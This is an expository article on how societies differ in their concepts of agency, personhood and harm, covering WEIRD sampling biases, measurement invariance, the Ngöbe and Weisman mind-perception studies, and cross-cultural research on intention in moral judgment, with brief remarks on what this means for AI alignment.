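# Cross-cultural variation in concepts of agency, personhood and harm

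## What it means for societies to differ in a concept

People in different societies sometimes disagree about what can act, who counts as a person, or what makes an act harmful. Anthropologists, cultural psychologists and philosophers study these disagreements. For example, the psychologists Abarbanell and Hauser gave Tseltal Maya participants in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, moral dilemmas in which someone can save several people, but one other person will die as a result. Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich (2020), in *Beyond WEIRD*, report that these participants judged letting others come to harm to be as bad as causing the same harm through action. People who answer such dilemmas online usually see an important difference between the two.

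The disagreement has practical consequences for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Suppose a user mentions two medicines that are dangerous together, and a chatbot answers the user's question without mentioning the danger. In the Maya participants' view, that silence could be as bad as recommending the mixture, while many other people would call it a lapse. A developer who instructs a system not to harm people has to take some position on such omissions and on who counts as "people". So do the raters whom companies pay to label a model's answers as safe or harmful, since models then learn from the labels. Theorists who try to prove that a system will stay under human control first need a definition of an agent. All of them mostly draw these concepts from their own intuitions or from published research.

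### Who takes part in the research

That research covers a small part of humanity. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) coined the term WEIRD for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies from which most psychological samples come. It cited a survey by the psychologist Arnett of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. About 68% of the subjects came from the United States, and 96% came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times more likely to take part in a study than a random person from outside the West.

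Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs point out in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* (2023) that psychologists had complained about their dependence on students since at least the 1940s. The 2010 paper by Henrich and colleagues added evidence that the people psychologists study most are also unusual. A narrow sample matters little if humans hardly vary on the trait being studied, or if the sampled group is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues argued that neither condition holds in many areas, including moral reasoning. Even vision provides an example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. According to the entry on WEIRD in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS), the illusion is strongest in WEIRD settings and does not occur among some foragers.

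Henrich and colleagues argued that psychologists cannot tell which parts of human psychology are shared and which are local while they go on sampling as they do. This claims less than their title might suggest, since they expected people everywhere to share much of their psychology and took no position on whether culture, environment or genes produce the differences.

Sampling in psychology has changed slowly. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) examined six of the field's leading journals and found that 59% of the samples in 2024 still came from the United States. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 articles in *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024, found that researchers had made limited progress in testing people in more places, but had become more careful about how far they generalize.

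Computing research has the same skew. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) reviewed five years of papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found that 73% of the participant samples were Western. The true figure is uncertain because they could identify the participants' country in only 39% of the papers that studied people. The non-Western share rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020.

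Research on AI fairness looks narrower still. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Of the 128 papers they could analyse from 2018 to 2022, 84% had only Western participants and 63% had only American ones. This is partly because researchers reuse convenient datasets. One set of German credit records, covering 1,000 people, appeared in 13 papers. The proportion is lower at ICWSM, a conference on social media, for which Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, cite a figure of 37% for papers with purely Western data.

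New AI tools can also rely on old samples. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can stand in for human participants in experiments. Its human data come from 12 original studies from 1946 to 2007 and 36 replications. All the original studies had WEIRD samples, all but one used university students, and the replications are still mostly Western. The benchmark's developers warn users not to interpret a good score as agreement with humanity at large.

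These counts don't show how the people left out of the samples would answer. A narrow sample is a reason to doubt that a finding holds everywhere, but researchers have to compare societies to learn whether it does, and they first need to know what sort of difference to look for.

### Four kinds of difference

The shallowest kind of difference is in what words mean. The closest equivalent words in two languages cover different things, though speakers of both may be able to think the same thoughts. The usual Chinese word for "immoral" applies more readily than the English word to uncivil behaviour such as spitting in the street. Describing the act in full instead of using the word may be enough to clear up a misunderstanding.

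A deeper difference is one of extension, where people share a concept but apply it to different things. Two neighbours may agree that it is wrong to hurt anything that can feel, while only one of them believes that a tree can feel. Better translation won't settle their disagreement, because they already understand each other.

People may also share a concept and agree on what falls under it, yet differ in how they use it, giving it different weight in judgment. Suppose a man burns down a neighbour's field by accident. Everyone accepts that it was an accident, but this nearly excuses him in one community and hardly matters in another. OECS reports such differences, describing WEIRD societies as the most attentive to intention and some others as giving mental states little or no role in moral judgment.

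Two societies differ in the structure of a concept when its parts, or the criteria for applying it, are related differently in each. The clearest example comes from personality research. Psychologists usually sort personality into five broad traits, the "Big Five", including conscientiousness. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, two dimensions best fit people's answers to personality questions, and Apicella and colleagues note that neither resembles the Big Five. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the Tsimane are more conscientious than Americans, because the behaviours that make up conscientiousness among Americans do not form a single trait among the Tsimane.

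What someone writing rules for an AI system needs to do depends on the kind of difference. If societies differ only in their words, the rule-writer needs a better translator. If they differ in a concept's extension or use, they have a real moral disagreement about which beings to protect or how much an excuse should count, and somebody has to settle it or find a compromise. If they differ in the concept's structure, there may be no common scale on which to base a compromise.

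Any of the first three could explain the Maya result. Perhaps the Tseltal word for "bad" covers a different range of things than the Spanish or English one. Perhaps the participants count standing by as a way of causing harm. Or perhaps they distinguish doing from allowing as clearly as anyone but give the distinction no weight.

### Translation, answering styles and neighbours

Researchers usually begin by checking the translation. In back-translation, one translator translates the questionnaire into the second language, another who has not seen the original translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches obvious errors and idioms. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, use the item "I feel blue" to ask whether the same question can measure depression in every group, since a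 literal translation might turn it into a statement about colour.

Back-translation is much less effective at detecting when two words treated as equivalents cover different acts. If every dictionary pairs the two words, both translators will follow the dictionary, and the original sentence will come back intact despite the difference. To find the difference, a researcher has to ask speakers of each language for examples of what their word applies to.

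Even when a questionnaire is translated perfectly, people in different countries may differ in how they tend to answer. Some people tend to agree with any statement, while others favour the ends or the middle of the scale. If one of these habits is more common in one country than in another, it can look like a difference of opinion. Researchers can correct for the habit of agreeing fairly simply by wording half the statements the opposite way, so that the habit raises the total on one half and lowers it on the other. A tendency to give extreme answers is harder to correct because it pushes scores towards both ends of the scale.

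People also judge themselves and others against those around them. *Effects of Reference Group Instructions on Big Five Trait Scores* describes an experiment in which participants read about a person whose behaviour stayed the same while the behaviour of the surrounding people changed. The more of those people ranked below the person on a trait, the higher participants rated the person on it. This may explain some odd national comparisons. *Narcissism in independent and interdependent cultures* reports that, as in earlier research, Japanese participants rated themselves less conscientious than Germans did, and suggests that the Japanese may have been applying a stricter local standard. Responses to a statement such as "I take care not to harm others" can also depend on local standards. Responses to a story about a particular act probably depend on them less, because the story leaves less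 for the reader to fill in.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a statistical check for some of these problems. They call it a test of measurement invariance, the condition under which the same questionnaire score means the same thing in two groups. It starts from a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, for example how strongly a person condemns letting others come to harm. The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected score for someone whose trait is at zero, a level researchers commonly set at the average. Error is everything else that moves an answer up or down, and it averages to zero over many people.

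Two groups can hold the same view and still have different average scores. Suppose both groups have a trait value of 2 and a loading of 1, and answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Group A has an intercept of 3, so its average is 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. Group B has an intercept of 4, perhaps because its members are readier to agree with any statement, so its average is 4 + 1 × 2 = 6. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that group B condemns standing by more strongly. Even if group B held a milder view than group A, with a trait value of 1.5, its average would be 5.5, still higher than group A's.

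Within each group, however, people with stronger views still score higher, and each extra unit of the trait still adds one point. The researcher can therefore test whether condemnation is related to a variable such as age in both groups. Unequal loadings undermine that comparison as well. Suppose group C has the same intercept as group A, 3, but a loading of 0.5. At a trait value of 2, group C scores 4 and group A scores 5, while at −2, group C scores 2 and group A scores 1. The two groups have the same trait value in each case, so both gaps are false, and the direction of the gap reverses.

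Researchers check for three levels of invariance in turn. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same traits in every group. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so a one-unit difference in the trait corresponds to the same difference in an item's score in every group. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too, which is required to compare average scores.

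Researchers test each level by forcing the relevant numbers to be equal across groups and measuring how much worse the model then fits the data. *Structural relationships between emotional intelligence, well-being, and psychological distress* applied this test to students from Oman, Kuwait and Jordan. Equal loadings made no significant difference to the fit (p = 0.301), while equal intercepts made it clearly worse (p < 0.001). The results therefore support comparing how the three traits relate to each other in each country, but not ranking the countries by distress. All three are Arab countries, so the problem can arise even without a comparison between Western and non-Western societies. Questionnaires about moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, have also often failed the equal-intercepts test.

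Researchers cannot tell from a failed test alone which kind of difference caused it. According to Fischer and Karl, the cause could be a single badly translated item, a trait that has a different meaning in one culture, or a sample that differs in education or reading ability. A difference of structure would produce configural failure, but a bad enough translation could too. A pass does not rule out every bias either. If a habit of agreeing raises scores on all the items by the same amount, and the items have similar loadings, researchers cannot statistically distinguish the habit from a real difference in view. This is another reason to word some of the statements the opposite way. Fischer and Karl complain that researchers too often compare groups despite a failed test, and would like more of them to stop there and report that the groups are not comparable.

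Experiments avoid part of the difficulty. When one group judges both an action and an omission, the researcher can subtract one average from the other, which cancels the intercept they share. A low loading would still shrink the gap. The Maya participants' answers showed no difference between doing and allowing, but the same participants were readier to accept one death for the sake of several lives when the death was a side effect. It is hard to see why a low loading would completely hide the first distinction but not the second.

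That leaves use and extension as the more likely readings. Apicella and colleagues report that interviews with the Maya, and with the Yali of New Guinea, pointed to local norms about kinship, witchcraft, vengeance and religion. If a person owes help to kin, failing to give it is already a serious wrong, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm makes less difference to people's judgements. This favours a difference of use, though the participants may still regard standing by as a way of causing harm.

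### Objections to the WEIRD label

Several critics accept the evidence about sampling but dislike the term "WEIRD". Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects that the world does not divide neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD people. The second category includes both Japanese office workers and Tsimane farmers, who may have little in common beyond not being Western. It also encourages researchers to generalize from one region to the rest. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, an analysis of nearly 1.5 million scientific abstracts and 60 large cross-cultural projects, found that researchers tend to draw conclusions about "non-WEIRD" cultures in general from Confucian East Asian societies.

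The label also makes it easy to treat countries as cultures. The CHI and FAccT audits both sort participants by nation, using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations, which classes every member of the European Union as Western but not Turkey. Sorting by nation would group the Tseltal Maya with the professional classes of Mexico City, as Mexicans. Linxen and colleagues concede that countries are not homogeneous and that their framework ignores class, race and other divisions within them. Syed (2026), in *Acronym Absurdity Constrains Psychological Science*, suspects that the catchy word came before the five features. Syed notes that Henrich and colleagues never explained why they chose those five, and that race and ethnicity are missing from the list.

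Apicella and colleagues, two of whom helped to coin the term WEIRD, reply that its inventors meant it as a rhetorical device to remind researchers that their usual subjects may not be typical. They never proposed a two-way split, and the original paper gave whole sections to variation among Western countries and within the United States. OECS compares dividing societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD to discovering penguins and classifying the rest of nature, including cobras and octopuses, as "non-penguins". It also argues against placing societies on a scale from more to less WEIRD, or treating the five letters as a theory of why people differ.

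This is a fair defence of the 2010 paper, but it applies less well to later work, since many researchers now use the label in the ways its inventors warned against. The label is still adequate for describing who took part in a study, but it is a poor explanation of why two groups judge differently. For that purpose, "Tseltal Maya in Chiapas" is far more useful than "non-WEIRD". One alternative is an online tool that uses global surveys to measure the cultural distance between particular populations. OECS recommends it for choosing whom to sample, whereas Syed sees it as another case of turning a slogan into a number.

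Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs think the original critique was too narrow. They argue that recruiting more varied participants doesn't change psychology's theories, methods and institutions, which are also WEIRD. Psychologists tend to look for explanations inside the individual, and their experiments resemble school tests, in which the researcher sets a problem and the participant solves it. This is a serious worry for the study of concepts, because a questionnaire can only detect differences that its designers thought to ask about. In Chiapas, responses to the dilemmas showed that a distinction was missing, but the researchers needed interviews to learn that kinship might help explain why.

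## What counts as an agent

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that can act. Nearly everyone would count an adult human as an agent and hardly anyone would count a shopping bag, but people disagree about many things in between, such as trees, storms and robots. They may also disagree about what makes something an agent. Psychologists usually study the question through mind perception. They ask people which beings can feel hunger or pain, remember, plan or think, and look for patterns in the answers.

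### The mind perception survey

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included humans from a fetus to an adult, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey about minds covered one of 18 capacities. In the survey on pain, visitors judged whether a five-year-old girl was more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee, then did the same for the other 77 pairs.

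The researchers averaged the answers for each character and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups capacities whose scores rise and fall together. Two groups accounted for 97% of the variation. Experience, by far the larger, covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness, pride and joy. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. "Agency" here has a narrower meaning than the capacity to act, and some later researchers call it "cognition" to avoid confusion.

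Agency and Experience correlated with different moral judgements. Respondents thought that characters they saw as having more Agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for Experience). They found it more painful to imagine harming characters they saw as having more Experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for Agency).

It is less clear whose ideas the two dimensions represent. The respondents were most often white, Christian and Democrat. Most of them completed only one survey, so the dimensions describe average responses and may not match how any one person thinks. The list of characters also included no plants or weather, so respondents could not say whether the sun, for example, has a mind.

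### The dispute over animism

Many Indigenous peoples hold that plants, minerals, thunder or the sea can perceive, respond and communicate. Scholars often call such beliefs animism but disagree about how to explain them. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García G., 2017) places Scott Atran, Pascal Boyer and Stewart Guthrie on one side of this debate. Their position rests on the theory that people everywhere have separate intuitive theories of physical things, living things and minds. A cloud, a plant and a person may all move towards the sun, but people explain the cloud's movement by physics, the plant's by biology and the person's by what the person wants. On this view, someone who believes that the thunder is listening has extended the theory of minds beyond its proper domain.

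Anthropologists such as Nurit Bird-David and Tim Ingold reject this explanation. In their view, animists have a different theory of agency, in which being an agent depends much more on interacting with other beings and one's surroundings than on having an inner mental life. If they are right, animists and their critics use different criteria for agency, so their concepts differ in structure, whereas the explanation given by Atran, Boyer and Guthrie implies a difference in extension, meaning which things each group counts as agents.

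Calling animism an "overextension" assumes that the Western boundary of agency is the correct one. As ojalehto and colleagues point out, it is quite plausible to see intention in the behaviour of plants if one does not take the human mind as the model, and some biologists now describe plants and bacteria as intelligent. But even without assuming that the Western boundary is correct, one can still suspect that everyone has the same concept of agency and disagrees only about where it applies.

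### Ranking plants, the sun and robots

To test the two explanations, ojalehto and colleagues compared students at an American university with Ngöbe adults on a forested Caribbean island in Panama, where about 600 people live by farming, fishing and diving. In the first experiment, 11 people from each group looked at photographs of 16 entities: four humans, three animals, two plants, the sun, clouds, rain, the ocean, rocks, a robot and a computer. They ranked the entities by how capable each was of thinking, communicating, telling right from wrong, feeling hunger or desiring things, and left out any they thought completely lacked the capacity. To keep the interviews short, each person ranked the entities on only about three of the five capacities.

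The second experiment had 24 Ngöbe participants and 35 students. It replaced thought and desire with memory, fear and pain, and added a bag as a test of whether people would credit anything at all with a mind. Here are the percentages of cases in which participants included each kind of thing:

| Kind of thing | Ngöbe, first experiment | US, first experiment | Ngöbe, second experiment | US, second experiment |
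|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93 | 85 | 95 | 99 |
| Animals | 100 | 83 | 98 | 98 |
| Plants | 55 | 21 | 70 | 39 |
| Sun, ocean, rocks (and rain and clouds in the first) | 45 | 8 | 31 | 4 |
| Robot and computer | 38 | 29 | 15 | 24 |
| Bag | – | – | 7 | 0 |

The two groups largely agreed about humans and animals, but in both experiments they differed widely over plants, the sun, the ocean and rocks. The evidence of a difference over machines is weaker. In the first experiment the students ranked the robot and computer higher but did not include them reliably more often, and in the second the difference in inclusion was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The researchers also collected these answers in 2011 and 2014, long before modern chatbots. Still, the Ngöbe participants were not just crediting everything with a mind, since they usually left out the machines and nearly always left out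 the bag.

In the first experiment, participants also explained their rankings, and the researchers counted how often certain ideas came up. Students mentioned consciousness more often than Ngöbe participants did (1.3 times per 100 words, against 0.2), for example by asking whether an animal knows what it is doing or merely follows instinct. Ngöbe participants talked more about visible interaction (1.8 mentions per 100 words, against 0.6) and about directedness (4.3 against 0.9), meaning that a thing has needs or goals or changes in an orderly way. One said that plants "have hunger, for the rain that falls". Many Ngöbe participants accepted barking as enough evidence that a dog communicates, while students often wanted to know whether the dog intended to convey a message.

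These explanations are the most direct evidence of a difference in structure, because they concern people's criteria and not just their judgments. They also come from the fewest people, ten in each group. The researchers designed the coding categories around their two hypotheses, and ojalehto was one of the two coders. Contrary to one prediction, students did not talk more than the Ngöbe about brains and other internal parts.

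Translation may have contributed too. The Spanish question about desire used the verb *esperar*, which can mean either to hope or to wait, and a Ngöbe participant explained that oceans "have a moment where they wait for the change". That person may have been answering a question about waiting, which would reflect a difference in wording rather than in concepts. But the gaps over plants and the sun remained in the second experiment, which did not ask about desire.

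As a check on language in the second experiment, eleven bilingual American students answered the same Spanish questions as the Ngöbe. Their answers did not differ reliably from those of students who used English, so the Spanish wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The check is weaker against the possibility that Ngöbe participants, some of whom regard Ngöbere as their main language, understand certain Spanish words differently from bilingual students in Chicago.

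### One concept or two

ojalehto and colleagues wanted stronger evidence that the Ngöbe have a relational concept of agency, so they put the questions to about half of the participants in a different form. The original wording asked, for example, which things are capable of feeling hungry. The relational wording added an object, as in hungry "for food or nutrients", or afraid "of enemies or plagues". If agency is a matter of interaction for the Ngöbe, they should find it more natural to credit a thing with a capacity when the question names what the thing interacts with. Ngöbe participants included 60% of the entities under the relational wording and 46% under the original, while the students' answers did not change reliably.

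The details fit the theory less well. The increase was reliable for the sun, ocean and rocks, but also for the machines and even the bag, and it was not reliable for plants. It is hard to see why a relational concept of agency would lead anyone to credit a bag with more of a mind. A simpler explanation, which the researchers themselves consider, is that asking whether something can hunger for nutrients may imply that it can feel hunger. They reply that this implication fits a relational view, and that the groups also differed under the original wording. The difference under the original wording supports the finding that the two groups count different things as agents, but it does little to show that they do so because they have different concepts.

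The researchers also tested which capacities participants attributed together. The students credited the robot and computer with cognition (communication, memory and morality) in 40% of cases, but with experience (hunger, pain and fear) in only 8%. Among Ngöbe participants, the figures were 17% and 12%. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Ngöbe participants distinguished experience from cognition in plants, but those who ranked plants high on one still tended to rank them high on the other (a correlation of 0.69, against 0.28 among the students).

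Ideas about life differed even more. Among the Ngöbe participants, 96% considered the ocean alive and 88% the sun, compared with 14% and 20% of the students. The Ngöbe also ranked life by degrees, whereas most students treated it as all or nothing. When the researchers compared plants, machines, and the sun, ocean and rocks, the Ngöbe attributed more cognition to whatever they considered more alive. The students showed no such relationship and were willing to credit a lifeless computer with memory.

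These patterns suggest a difference in structure, though some of the correlations are hard to interpret. Students almost never credited the sun or rocks with anything, so their answers varied too little for a correlation to show up easily. The researchers also combined responses to the two wordings. Because the relational wording raised Ngöbe attributions of both experience and cognition, combining the responses could have made experience and cognition look more closely connected than they are.

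Finally, the researchers ignored which group each participant came from and applied cultural consensus modelling. This technique treats the rankings as answers to a test with no known answer key, then estimates how many keys the participants share and how closely each person follows one. One key and two keys both fitted the data, and the researchers chose two, partly because their earlier work had found overall agreement with subgroup differences. The method assigned 31 of the 35 students to one key and 14 of 22 Ngöbe participants to the other.

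The other eight Ngöbe participants gave rankings closer to the key that most students followed. The Ngöbe participants who followed the Ngöbe-majority key were more likely to live by subsistence work and to regard Ngöbere as their main language, but they were also more likely to have heard the relational wording. Among them, older people and those with less schooling followed it most closely. It would therefore be misleading to speak of a single Ngöbe concept of agency. The students may not represent Americans in general either. They all came from introductory psychology classes, and those further along in their studies fitted the student-majority key better.

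The experiments provide good evidence that the Ngöbe and the students count different things as agents, since the gaps over plants and the sun were large and the second experiment reproduced them. The evidence that their concepts differ in structure is promising but weaker. ojalehto and colleagues argue that simple overextension cannot explain why the Ngöbe include more natural things and the students more machines. Yet two groups could share a concept and still apply it to different things, if one believes that the sea responds to people and the other that computers really remember. A difference in criteria would count against a shared concept, but the best evidence for such a difference comes from interviews with 20 people. A larger study could ask Ngöbe and American participants about an unfamiliar object and vary whether it seems conscious and whether it responds to its surroundings.

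### Where emotions belong

Surveys like these focus on what goes on inside a being. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara (2019) share Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs's suspicion that this focus on the individual is Western. Willard and McNamara expect some abilities, such as understanding what others intend, to be similar everywhere, but note that ethnographers have recorded variation in almost every other aspect of how societies think about minds.

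The psychologist Kara Weisman led a much larger comparison, published in 2021, of 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. According to UMass Amherst, the team asked simple questions, such as whether beetles get hungry or feel love, about things as varied as a rock, a mobile phone, a child and a ghost. They used factor analysis to see which abilities went together. In all five countries, among both adults and children, answers about thought and memory formed a separate group from answers about hunger and pain. Weisman told Sloat, in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions*, that people sometimes attribute hunger and pain to a chicken but not memory, and sometimes do the reverse for other beings.

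People grouped social emotions, such as love, pride and guilt, less consistently across countries. Adults in the United States, Thailand and China treated them as a third group, which the researchers called "heart", alongside body and mind. There was no equivalent group in Ghana or Vanuatu. In Ghana, Sloat reports, feeling love and feeling proud were closer to the abilities of the mind. In Vanuatu, pride went with bodily sensations and happiness with cognition. People in all five countries recognized the emotions but related them differently to other capacities.

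In *What the mind is*, Malle (2021) thinks that the difference may be smaller than it looks. The survey covered 23 capacities, but none involved morality or understanding other people's thoughts. When American studies have included such items, the items have formed a strong group of their own, and emotions have grouped more closely with experience. Malle suggests that including them might also have separated emotion from cognition in Ghana and Vanuatu. A more recent study of US adults' ideas about infants and children, *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025), supports the general point that emotions don't always group the same way. In that study, they fell into two groups, one for social connection and one for negative feelings such as distress.

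So the structure researchers find depends partly on what they ask, even within one country. But the team asked about the same 23 capacities everywhere, and the missing items did not cause emotions to merge with cognition in Thailand or China. Something about the participants in Ghana and Vanuatu must therefore have contributed.

Learning is one likely explanation. UMass Amherst reports that children resembled the adults around them most in separating mind from body and least in where they placed emotions. The researchers conclude that children may be predisposed to distinguish mind from body but have to learn the social and moral value of different parts of mental life. They link the results in Ghana to a concern with protecting private thoughts from malicious people, and those in Vanuatu to the importance of social harmony. Luhrmann (2021), the anthropologist who led the wider project, writes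 in *Mind* that societies differ in what they believe thought can do and where they draw the boundary between mind and world.

### Animal minds and children's minds

Two studies from 2026 found more agreement. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities. They asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings and, if so, whether they think and feel as humans do. The researchers estimated an 88% probability that a child of about 11, the average age, would say that animals have thoughts, and a 97% probability that the child would say they have feelings. The same child would very likely say that animals' thoughts are different from human ones (78%), but would probably say that their feelings are the same (65%).

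Adults nearly always credited animals with both thoughts and feelings. Most also said that animals think differently from humans (an estimated 57% in rural communities and 80% in urban ones). They were far more divided over feelings. Adults in 11 communities were more likely to call animals' feelings similar to human ones than different, while adults in 10 were more likely to call them different. The communities differ mainly in how far they apply ideas about human thought and feeling to animals.

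Neldner and colleagues describe the belief that human thought is special as potentially universal. This is a little too strong, since children in one rural community in the Republic of the Congo and one in Colombia were more likely to call animals' thoughts the same as ours. The adult samples were also small, with at most about ten people per community. More seriously, "different" does not have to mean "lesser". A 16-year-old in Zambia said animals think differently because they don't speak our language, but thought they understand. Someone who believes every species has its own way of thinking would also answer "different", without regarding humans as exceptional.

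Adolescents from the Hai//om, a forager community in Namibia, were a different kind of exception. The researchers estimated a 70% chance that a 17-year-old there would deny that animals have thoughts and a 21% chance that they would affirm it, although Hai//om adults answered much like adults elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the adolescents may have been learning a norm against claiming to know what goes on in other minds. If so, their answers reflect what they felt entitled to say and may not show that they have a different concept of animals.

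The other study, *How Does the Mind Grow?* (Meng, Oguni and colleagues, 2026), asked adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States when they think 40 mental capacities first develop. In every country, the answers fell along two dimensions. People expected capacities such as seeing, hunger, pain and fear to come early, and others, such as remembering events and making choices, to come later. In a follow-up in Japan, participants tended to attribute the early group to nature and the later group to nurture.

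The researchers found no difference in structure among the six samples. Meng had expected cultural differences and called the result "very unexpected", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow*. However, Meng does not claim the pattern is universal. The researchers recruited participants online, which leaves out many of the people whose ideas might differ most. They asked only about human development, while Neldner and colleagues asked only about animals in relation to humans. Ngöbe and American participants largely agreed about humans and animals too, and neither 2026 study asked about plants, the ocean or the sun.

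## Intention, outcome and group responsibility

People who agree about what someone intended may still disagree about how much the intention matters when that person has hurt someone. Many psychologists have assumed that people everywhere judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, call this the moral intent hypothesis and distinguish two versions. In the strong version, humans as a species consider a person's reasons for acting in most moral judgements, especially when someone is harmed. In the weak version, these reasons matter in every society, but how much depends on the society and the situation.

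### Ten societies

Barrett and colleagues tested both versions on 322 people in ten societies. The two Western societies were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. The other eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, which earlier studies of the hypothesis had left out. They included the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Tsimane, and Indigenous villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

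Each participant heard four short stories, in which someone hit another person, took another person's bag, poisoned the village water supply or ate a forbidden food. The wrongdoer acted on purpose in one story and by accident in another, for example by mistaking the bag for his own. The other two stories did not mention his intention but gave him a motive for or against the act, such as seeing that the bag held valuables or that it held nothing worth having. Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

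A motive affected the answers about as much as a stated intention, so the researchers sorted all the stories into "high intent" and "low intent". They then estimated how far intent shifted answers towards the harsh end of the scale:

log odds of a harsher answer (high intent) = log odds of a harsher answer (low intent) + 1.62

High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by about five (e^1.62 ≈ 5). If half the listeners call an accidental act "bad" or "very bad" (odds of 1 to 1), the model predicts that about 83% would say the same of the deliberate version (odds of 5 to 1).

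The size of the effect depended on the type of wrongdoing and on the society. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for forbidden food, a borderline significant effect (p = 0.055). Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Yasawans or the Himba. In the stories of theft and poisoning, which participants considered the most harmful to the victims, the Hadza, Himba and Yasawans gave intent little or no weight. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong version.

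In a second set of stories, one man always hit another, but his excuse varied. He was defending himself, or clearing his way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire, or mentally ill, or wrongly convinced that he was breaking up a fight. In one story he sincerely believed, unlike his neighbours, that hitting weak people to toughen them up was praiseworthy. Self-defence and the fire excused him almost completely in nearly every society. Mental illness and the honest mistake were good excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but no excuse in Yasawa. His unusual moral beliefs did not reduce the blame in any society.

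Barrett and colleagues conclude that the weak version holds, since even the Yasawans, who showed no effect of intent in any of the first four stories, accepted self-defence. (The researchers did not collect answers about excuses from the Himba, but the Himba did respond to intent in at least one of the first stories.) However, people might accept self-defence without considering anyone's thoughts. A bystander can see a knife or a fire much more easily than a mistake or an illness, which were the excuses the Yasawans rejected. Their answers would also fit a rule of excusing people only for circumstances that everyone can observe.

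### Opacity of mind

Such a rule would make sense in Yasawa. In parts of the Pacific, and in some communities in Central America and the Arctic, people hold that nobody can know what someone else is thinking, and often that it is wrong to guess. Anthropologists call this opacity of mind. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes how parents in some of these societies teach children to talk about what they can see, for example to say that another child is crying rather than that the child is sad. The Hai//om adolescents in Namibia who denied that animals have thoughts may have been learning a similar norm.

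McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, tested whether opacity of mind explains the Yasawans' judgements. They compared 151 Yasawans with 561 Canadians and Americans and with 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India as indentured labourers. Indo-Fijians also depend heavily on their families but have no norm against discussing other people's thoughts. The researchers separated intention from outcome by adding failed attempts, in which someone means harm but none results, and innocent acts that harm nobody. Here are the ratings of how good or bad the acts were, in points above or below each group's own rating of accidents, on a scale from −2 to +2:

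| Kind of act | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent and harmless | +0.81 | +1.13 | +0.78 |
| Accident | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attempt | +0.20 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Deliberate harm | −0.29 | −1.36 | −0.66 |

Only the Yasawans considered accidents worse than failed attempts. The difference was small, and borderline significant for punishment. They still took intention into account, since they judged deliberate harm worse than either.

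Causing harm by accident lowered a person's rating by about the same amount in Yasawa (0.81 points) as in North America (0.78). When no harm resulted, however, a bad intention lowered the rating by 0.61 points in Yasawa and by 1.28 in North America. The main difference therefore seems to be that Yasawans give less weight to intentions, rather than more weight to outcomes. They rated accidents 0.37 points lower than North Americans did, but they also rated harmless, innocent acts 0.35 points lower, so that gap may come from how they use the scale.

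The Indo-Fijians gave the most weight to intention, even though they live in the same country as the Yasawans and also value close family ties. Collectivism alone therefore does not explain why people in some societies care less about intentions.

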